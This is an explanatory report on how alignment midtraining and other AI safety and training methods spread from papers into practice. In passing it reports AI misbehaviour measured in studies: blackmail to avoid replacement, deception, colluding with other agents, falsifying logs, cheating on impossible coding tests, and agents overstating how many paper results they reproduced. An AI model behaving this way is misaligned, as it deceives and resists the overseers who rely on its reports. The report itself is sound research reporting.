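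OpenAI used the multiple-choice tests that Tice and colleagues had published. The three versions ranked in the expected order, although the gaps were smaller than in the original study and smaller still on the textbook questions. OpenAI also says the harm from the bad examples tended to disappear during later training.

The chat results are harder to interpret. The tests covered, among other things, deception in situations drawn from real ChatGPT conversations, compliance with OpenAI's published rules, and willingness to blackmail someone to avoid replacement. Both kinds of document helped, most clearly on the blackmail test and on a set of questions about difficult moral trade-offs. But the good examples worked better on the blackmail test, and the bad examples worked better on the moral questions. So the documents had some effect that persisted through reinforcement learning, but the model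 doesn't seem to be imitating the AI systems it has read about. OpenAI suggests that both sets may simply have made questions of alignment more prominent to the model.

This explanation is harder to assess because there was no fourth version trained on the same amount of unrelated text. Part of the improvement on the chat tests could have come from the extra training stage itself.

In agentic tests, a model carries out a task by taking actions, often with software tools. OpenAI used some to check for secret rule-breaking and others with impossible programming problems, which a model can pass only by cheating. The version trained on good examples did best on tests of colluding with other AI agents and falsifying logs, but worst on one that involved checking long documents. Alignment midtraining had no overall effect on the agentic tests, which is the most important result for a developer because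 these tests are the closest to how people increasingly use AI.

OpenAI called the findings preliminary and listed reasons the method might still work. It had tried only one kind of document, 340 million tokens might be too few, and documents added earlier might have a more lasting effect. It also warned that such training could make models better at recognising tests instead of better behaved.

The outside group replied by stressing that its documents had not reduced the model's abilities, that the multiple-choice differences had survived heavy reinforcement learning, and that chat behaviour had improved, especially early in that training. It also pointed to gains on the agentic tests that most resembled its documents. But it accepted that the improvement was not general and that learning to act well from written descriptions might be difficult. It agreed that making the subject prominent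 probably explained most of the effect.

The team was confident that better documents would improve agentic behaviour more, since it had made these in a few days to answer a narrow experimental question. That is a fair defence of the general method, but OpenAI's results give only limited support for the prediction.

### Why the data was easy to try

Every developer of language models already has software that trains a model to predict text. OpenAI could therefore use the documents without installing anyone else's program or showing outsiders its model or code. The test questions were just as easy to reuse. A training program written for another group's system would probably have needed a lot of rewriting.

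OpenAI could train on the published data, but most of the original effect did not appear in its system. Data that anyone can train on can still produce different results in a larger model with different post-training.

Convenience affects the choice of training stage too. Geodesic Research, which ran the original study, has since moved away from full pretraining runs, partly because leading developers told it that midtraining is easier to add to their systems. OpenAI gave a similar reason for testing midtraining. But midtraining may be less effective. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short first-person moral reflections to about a tenth of the documents in a model's training text. Midtraining was enough for resisting jailbreaks, but models that saw the reflections from the start made better choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas than models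 that saw them only in midtraining. That gap grew from about 4 percentage points to 19 when the team used a larger model and more text.

Personal contacts may also have helped the data reach OpenAI. Tomek Korbak, the lead author of OpenAI's report, had worked on shaping models' behaviour during pretraining as early as 2023, and by mid-2026 was an adviser to Geodesic Research. The case is therefore not evidence that a company would use a dataset from strangers just because it was easy to use.

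### Trying the method and adopting it

A trial like OpenAI's takes only some researchers' time and some computing power, and no customer notices if the method fails. To adopt the method, a company has to make it work alongside the rest of its training and risk a worse product. OpenAI's report doesn't say that any released model used the data, and the results gave the company little reason to use it.

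Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, published in June 2026, also describes a trial. Researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about how Gemini behaves, followed by example conversations. They wrote the documents themselves, using published methods. One was a variant from *Model Spec Midtraining* by Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), who had released code for training a model on discussions of its own rules. Generic documents about good AI systems can't give an assistant the particular character a company wants, which limits how far one shared dataset can spread.

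Even with published instructions, the researchers spent many weeks without a positive result, and midtraining often severely damaged the model's abilities. They eventually got improvements on most of their safety tests, and the gains often added to those from the example conversations. They do not say that Google uses the method in released versions of Gemini.

Anthropic does say that it uses a form of the method. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training on stories about admirable AI characters and on documents about the constitution that sets out how Anthropic's Claude models should behave. Anthropic has applied the report's techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. In one experiment, training on a large set of these documents and stories cut a model's rate of blackmail in a fictional scenario from 65 to 19 percent, although none of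 the stories was specifically about blackmail.

Tice and colleagues used Opus 4.5 to write their questions, so Anthropic had trained the model before their study existed and without their published dataset. Geodesic Research cites Anthropic's work as evidence that leading developers now use "these techniques" in production. That is true of the general approach, but no developer appears to have said that it trained a released model on the group's own documents.

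Kutasov and colleagues also found that the benefit lasted through reinforcement learning, which seems to contradict OpenAI's result. But their reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers to technical problems. Anthropic's documents also explained the principles behind good behaviour, while OpenAI's mostly described AI systems making particular choices. Either difference could explain the disagreement. Geodesic Research notes that Anthropic's report lacks the detail needed to repeat the work, so outsiders can't easily find out which one does. Anthropic also changed its example conversations and its reinforcement learning, so the improvement in its released models doesn't show how much the documents contributed.

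Independent tests suggest that the effect can be fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested models with up to 110 billion weights on an invented job of assigning crews to trading voyages. They trained one model on 190 million tokens about a charter for sharing the work fairly, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew gave the same answer. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew reduced this to 13 percent.

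The model still described and endorsed the charter in conversation, so a developer who only asked about its values might not have noticed the change. In a separate experiment, the charter had much less influence after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. Baines and colleagues conclude that the public evidence is too weak to show that midtraining solves the hardest problems of alignment. But they based their versions on published methods, and they expect that leading developers have better ones.

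## Studies that count many methods, and the cost of working from a paper

Alignment midtraining attracted enough attention that anyone can find out who tried it and what happened. Most published methods have no such record, so we can learn little from well-known cases about what usually happens to a method after publication. Two studies from 2026 avoid this problem by counting whole groups of papers. Pan traced reinforcement-learning methods into the frameworks that developers use for training. Chu and colleagues tested the software of safety benchmarks and compared the results with how often other researchers cited the benchmarks.

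### From papers to training frameworks

Pan started with the records of 139,135 computer-science papers posted to a public archive between January 2025 and June 2026. Of these, 6,939 mentioned both language models and reinforcement learning in the title or abstract. Pan labelled 1,598 of them as proposing a general method, meaning a new or modified part of the training process intended for language models in general rather than for a single task. A manual check of 200 papers matched these labels for 188.

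Next, Pan searched the code history of seven open-source frameworks, including Hugging Face's TRL and NVIDIA's NeMo RL. Frameworks often give the same method different names, so Pan matched the names to a catalogue of methods and looked for code files that cited a paper. Pan counted a method as included if an implementation reached the main version of a framework's code.

Only 37 of the 1,598 methods (2.3 percent) reached that stage. Seven of them are now in three or more frameworks, and one is on by default in every run. Four other frameworks met Pan's criteria, but adding them would have raised the rate only to 2.4 percent.

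One of the successes, clip-higher, shows how small such a method can be. Reinforcement learning changes a model in many small steps, and the training program limits how far each step can go. A common rule is to maximise

min(r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high)·A).

Here r is the probability that the updated model gives to a token, divided by the probability the token had when the model wrote the answer. A is positive if the answer scored better than average and negative if it scored worse. The clip function replaces r with the nearest limit whenever r is outside the range. If both limits are 0.2 away from 1, and a token in a good answer starts with a probability of 1 percent, the formula stops favoring further increases in that step once the probability reaches 1.2 percent. Clip-higher raises only the upper limit, so unlikely tokens can gain more probability in each step. This helps to stop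 the model from settling too early on a few ways of answering. The first framework added clip-higher one day after the paper appeared, and all seven now offer it.

Methods that frameworks added were usually added quickly, after a median of about 30 days. But Pan found that the share of papers reaching a framework within 180 days fell from 6.9 percent to 1.3 percent, because the number that did so stayed between five and seven per quarter while the quarterly total rose from 72 papers to 386.

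### What set the included methods apart

Pan compared 31 of the successful methods from 2025 with a random sample of 150 others from the same quarters to see how they differed. The people who recorded each paper's features did not know which group it belonged to.

| Feature of the paper | Included | Not included |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to training code | 44% | 44% |
| Trained a model with at least 30 billion weights | 41% | 10% |
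| Changed a coefficient, limit or weight in an existing loss | 29% | 9% |
| Added a training stage or another model | 26% | 53% |
| Had an author from industry | 90% | 64% |
| Addressed a training failure that someone had observed | 84% | 70% |

The first row counts against the packaging explanation, but less strongly than the matching figures suggest. With only 31 papers in one group, the true shares could easily differ by 15 or 20 points in either direction. When a second reader checked some of the papers, code release was one of the two features the readers disagreed on most. Pan also counted only links in the first version of each paper, and a link doesn't show whether the code runs.

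Even if the figures are exactly right, the authors' code might not matter here because framework developers have to fit a method into their own program, and an engineer who can write the method from its formula gains little from seeing it in somebody else's software. The job is often small; the contributions that maintainers accepted changed a median of 117 lines in the framework's main package. For 18 of the 37 included papers, at least one implementation came from a named person who was not an author.

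The difference in model size fits the effectiveness explanation better. A trial on a model with 30 billion weights is closer to a commercial training run than a trial on a small one, and most of the widely included methods address failures that appear in long or large runs. But a team that can afford such a trial probably has other advantages, such as a well-known name or contacts among framework developers. Pan ruled out one version of this objection by leaving out every paper from a company that maintains one of the frameworks. Among the remaining papers, 6 of the 19 included had trained a large model, compared with 9 of the 119 others.

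The preference for small changes is a preference for simple methods. It doesn't seem to come from a wish to write less code, since accepted contributions that changed a coefficient were about as long as those that added a new term to the loss. Maintainers may like a small change because they can offer it as one setting, see what it affects and leave it off for everyone else.

### Methods that nobody proposed

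Pan searched 26,960 public discussions, bug reports and code contributions across the seven frameworks for the 1,561 general methods that no framework had included, and found no mention of 1,500 of them and only passing mentions of another 21. Maintainers declined or redirected proposals for just 12. Some authors may have contacted maintainers privately, but most seem never to have asked anyone to adopt their method.

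Those who did ask often got no answer. Of 28 code contributions that maintainers had not accepted, 17 were still open after a median of 196 days, and 13 of those had no reply from anyone with a record of approving changes. TRL's maintainers were more decisive. They declined or redirected 10 of 18 proposals, often because they saw too little demand or too much maintenance work.

Training results had little visible influence on which contributions were accepted. About 30 percent of accepted contributions included them, compared with about 32 percent of the others. NeMo RL's reviewers were stricter and asked for results in 8 of the 13 contributions they accepted. One NeMo RL developer implemented a correction to the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point, then withdrew it because experiments showed no gain. The correction was added a year later as part of a bug fix.

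Pan did not study safety techniques as a group, so 2.3 percent should not be treated as their success rate. The methods that spread mostly made training more stable, which directly benefited the developers who used them. Many safety techniques, such as watermarking, mostly benefit other people. Many, including watermarking and alignment midtraining, also don't need to be added to a reinforcement-learning framework. Pan's finding about missing proposals seems more likely to apply to safety techniques. A safety researcher who publishes a new training objective and waits for developers to notice is in much the same position as the researchers who proposed those 1,500 methods.

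The closest safety counterpart is a survey of open-weight developers by Casper and colleagues, who checked the documentation of popular models for five kinds of safeguard, ranging from choosing safer training data to releasing a model in stages. The documentation for EXAONE-Deep, a language model from LG AI Research, mentions none of the five. The survey records what developers wrote, while Pan mainly recorded what frameworks contain, so neither study can trace a safety technique all the way from a paper into a product.

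### Benchmarks that run

Chu and colleagues studied papers from the two years after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. They collected every benchmark they could find on jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucination, 31 in all, and compared them with 382 other papers on these subjects from four reading lists that researchers maintain on GitHub.

The team measured adoption by citations per day, excluding citations by a benchmark's own authors. Benchmarks with code that the testers could run had significantly more citations per day than those without accessible code (p = 0.004). The difference was also significant for benchmarks whose code ran without changes, but not for those whose code needed repairs. The team scored the code with Pylint, which checks whether software follows good coding practice, and recorded how often the authors updated it. Neither measure was related to citations, so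 researchers seem to care whether code works but not whether it is tidy.

The result is less secure than its p-value suggests, because only about seven of the 31 benchmarks had no code to run. Benchmarks by prominent authors also had more citations, which may explain part of the pattern. Popularity may also have led to working code, since a popular benchmark has more users to report faults for its authors to fix, and the testers tried the code after most of the citations had accumulated.

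Working code is probably more important for benchmarks than for techniques, because people use a benchmark to compare their scores with other people's and so need to run the same test. A technique can spread as an idea, as Aaronson's watermarking rule did from a talk and an interview.

Code that almost works can make those comparisons unreliable. Six of the 27 benchmark repositories had unresolved problems with OpenAI's programming library, which had changed its commands in a major update. One of the two testers rewrote the old commands according to OpenAI's guide, while the other wrote extra code to make them work with the new library. Both versions ran, but neither tester could be sure that they gave the same results.

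Citations are also only a rough measure of use. The study's other measure was GitHub stars, and stars per day correlated only moderately with citations per day (0.47).

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Chu and colleagues found that code was associated with success, and Pan did not, but they measured different things. Pan recorded whether a paper linked to code, while Chu and colleagues' clearest result for benchmarks was about whether the code ran. When Chu and colleagues looked only at whether code and data were available, the association with citations fell just short of significance (p = 0.058), so neither study found a clear effect of availability alone. This is a reason for caution about the higher average citation counts of papers with public code, since that correlation also ignores whether the code works.

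Users' different needs may explain the remaining difference. Someone running a benchmark wants the authors' exact program, while a framework developer wants a formula that fits into an existing framework. If so, runnable code would matter a good deal for research uptake and much less for inclusion in frameworks. The two studies suggest this but can't confirm it, because they covered different kinds of work and used different measures of success. A better test would track the same techniques in both research and frameworks.

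### How much released code is ready to use

Little research code is easy to install. Wolter and Veeramacheneni (2025), in *Position: More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, searched every GitHub repository linked in papers from a large machine-learning conference. Only about a quarter had the files that Python's standard installer needs to set up the software. In 2024, 95 percent had an introductory page, but only 39 percent had one of the usual files listing the other software they needed. Some of the linked repositories probably held other people's established tools, so the figures for authors' own code may be worse.

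Only about half of the repositories had a licence. Without one, GitHub's terms let other people view and copy a project on the site but not use it in other ways. This probably deters companies more than students. The supply of code may also be shrinking. According to *Position*, the study of citations at five conferences, the share of papers with public code fell at all five in 2025.

Toolkits can make up for some of these shortcomings. *AISafetyLab* (2025) collects methods for attacking and defending models, along with seven methods for scoring their answers, partly because researchers had found the existing methods hard to compare. Including a defence in the toolkit makes it easier to use as a baseline, much as EasyEdit did for ROME, but doesn't show that anyone uses it to protect a product.

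Packaging may matter most to developers who build products on models that other companies have trained. Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 such developers and surveyed another 86 for *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*. Eight of the 18 said they relied on their model suppliers to follow good safety practice, and four relied on popular models, datasets and software libraries. Seven filtered their models' inputs or outputs, one of them with Llama Guard, a ready-made filter from Meta. In the survey, poor documentation and a shortage of staff were the highest-rated obstacles, both at 4.26 out of 5.

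These developers seem unlikely to rebuild a safety technique from a paper. They will mostly use whatever comes with the model or takes an afternoon to install. However, the study relied on people's accounts of their own habits and did not trace particular techniques, so it can't show how often they would have adopted a technique if it had been better packaged.

### Rebuilding a method by hand

Rebuilding a method from a paper used to take a skilled person between a few days and several years, and the attempt could fail. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) reports attempts to do this for 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017. Raff wrote all the code without looking at the authors' versions. Of the 255 attempts, 162 (64 percent) succeeded, which usually meant confirming at least three-quarters of the paper's claims. The longest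 attempt took four and a half years of on-and-off work.

Clear writing made the most difference. Raff recorded how many times he had to read each paper before he had fully programmed its method, and he reproduced every paper that needed only one reading. Papers that listed their settings were more likely to be reproduced, and papers with more equations per page were less likely. Raff had access to a computing cluster but never reproduced a paper that needed one, which suggests that methods large AI companies developed on their own models may be hard to rebuild.

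Help from authors was also important. Raff wrote to authors about 50 papers and reproduced 22 of the 26 whose authors replied, but only 1 of the 24 whose authors didn't. A few emails may therefore partly substitute for released code, and studies that count repositories miss this. Authors may also be more willing to answer questions about methods that work.

Papers whose authors had released code were not significantly easier to rebuild from the text alone (p = 0.21), so people who share code apparently don't write much clearer papers than others.

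Raff's success rate is probably higher than it would be for typical new methods. One person made all the attempts and chose the papers out of interest, and a sizeable share described famous algorithms that lecture notes also explained. Having the code doesn't guarantee success either. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) cites a team that tried to reproduce eight language processing papers from their public code and data and succeeded with two.

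### What AI agents can rebuild

AI agents can now do much of this work. PaperBench, which Starace and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether agents can replicate 20 conference papers without the authors' code. The papers' authors helped write the detailed marking schemes. *Position* reports that Paper2Code, a system of several language-model agents that writes a program from a paper, scored roughly 45 percent overall on a public benchmark.

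Agents now find it much easier to run existing code than to write it from a description. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) note in *RECLAIM* that recent models score close to the maximum on CORE-Bench, a test of rerunning published code. But CORE-Bench includes only papers whose code is known to give the right results, while RECLAIM uses papers as their authors left them.

Salunkhe and colleagues chose 100 papers from a 2025 conference and picked one result from each for an agent to reproduce. They gave each attempt a fixed amount of computing time, up to 96 hours on a high-end graphics processor. Each of four AI models attempted every paper once. Another model then checked the logs and files from each run rather than relying on the agent's account.

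| What the authors released | What the agent had to do | Success rate of the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | Run or evaluate the existing model | 41% |
| Code and data, but no weights | Train the model first | 27% |
| No code, though the data was public | Write the method from the paper | 15% |

Some of the gap between the first and last rows comes from the extra work of training a model. The last two rows better show how much the code itself helps, but they cover different papers, and those without code may have been harder for other reasons. Across all four agents, 60 of 268 attempts with released code succeeded, compared with 13 of 132 without it.

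The strongest models would probably do better. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, and each agent had only one try. Most failed attempts also stopped long before their time ran out, using 29 percent of it on average, so agents might do better just by working longer. The 15 percent figure is best read as what cheaper agents could do without help in 2026, and it will probably soon be out of date.

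An attempt already cost only about $12 on average, and a confirmed success about $66, including the failed attempts. A success must cost more for papers without code, because fewer attempts succeeded, but even several hundred dollars would be much less than the cost of a month of an engineer's time.

A larger and less controlled trial gave similarly mixed results. Hugging Face and AlphaXiv, a site for discussing papers, invited people to use coding agents on papers from ICML 2026, a major conference. In *Reproducing ICML 2026*, a guide for the agents, Hugging Face told them to identify each paper's claims and keep a log as they tested them. Abid (2026), in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, reports that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. Automated judges confirmed at least one claim in 51 percent of the papers, but only 266, or 12 percent, were fully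 reproduced. Separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

### Checking the result

Those conflicting results point to a problem that remains even when code is easy to write. In RECLAIM, the most common mistake was implementing the method without comparing any part of it with the paper's numbers. This happened in 63 of the 400 attempts, including 38 on papers without code. When successful agents had to rebuild a part, they usually tested it against a published result before spending computing time on it.

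The agents' own reports of success were unreliable. They reported reproducing 128 results, but the checks confirmed only 73. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43, but only 10 were confirmed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which did best overall, reported 19, but 27 were confirmed. In another 76 attempts, the agent followed the right procedure but got a result too far from the published number. Salunkhe and colleagues could not tell whether the agent had made a mistake, the computers had introduced random differences, or the paper was wrong.

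A small calculation shows why this matters to someone deciding whether to adopt a technique. Suppose the technique has an even chance of working, and a rebuild has a probability q of being faithful to the paper. Suppose also that a faithful rebuild works whenever the technique does, and that an unfaithful one never works. If the rebuild fails, the probability that the technique is sound after all is

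(1 − q) / (2 − q).

With q at 15 percent, this comes to 46 percent, so the user has learned almost nothing from the failure. With q at 90 percent, it comes to 9 percent, and the user can reasonably move on. Released code is valuable partly because it raises q, though not to 100 percent, since even the authors' code can differ from the paper, as ROME's did for about two years. An agent's independent version could help expose such errors, because a disagreement between the two programs would give somebody a reason to look for one.

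Safety techniques from large companies are especially hard to check. RECLAIM's papers had public data and a published result to reproduce. OpenAI tested deliberative alignment on its own models with its own policies, so an outsider with an exact copy of the training code still couldn't reproduce the published scores. Easier programming would not have removed every past delay, since Hugging Face's rebuild of Constitutional AI also depended on newer models and training methods.

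Being able to rebuild a technique easily weakens the simplest version of the packaging explanation, that people ignore a technique because writing the code takes too long. This applies mainly to techniques that are small, have public data and come with a clear number to match, such as a new unlearning loss. For other techniques, packaging can still save users a lot of work, but more of that saving comes from trained models, test data and expected results than from the code. Salunkhe and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI both describe a similar change in their own research, where staff increasingly let agents run experiments but still decide which results to trust.

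More code could also make shared frameworks harder to maintain. An agent can write a hundred-line contribution in minutes, but a maintainer still has to decide whether it is correct and worth supporting for years. Many of the contributions in Pan's study were already waiting for a reply, and the queue will probably grow as code becomes easier to write.
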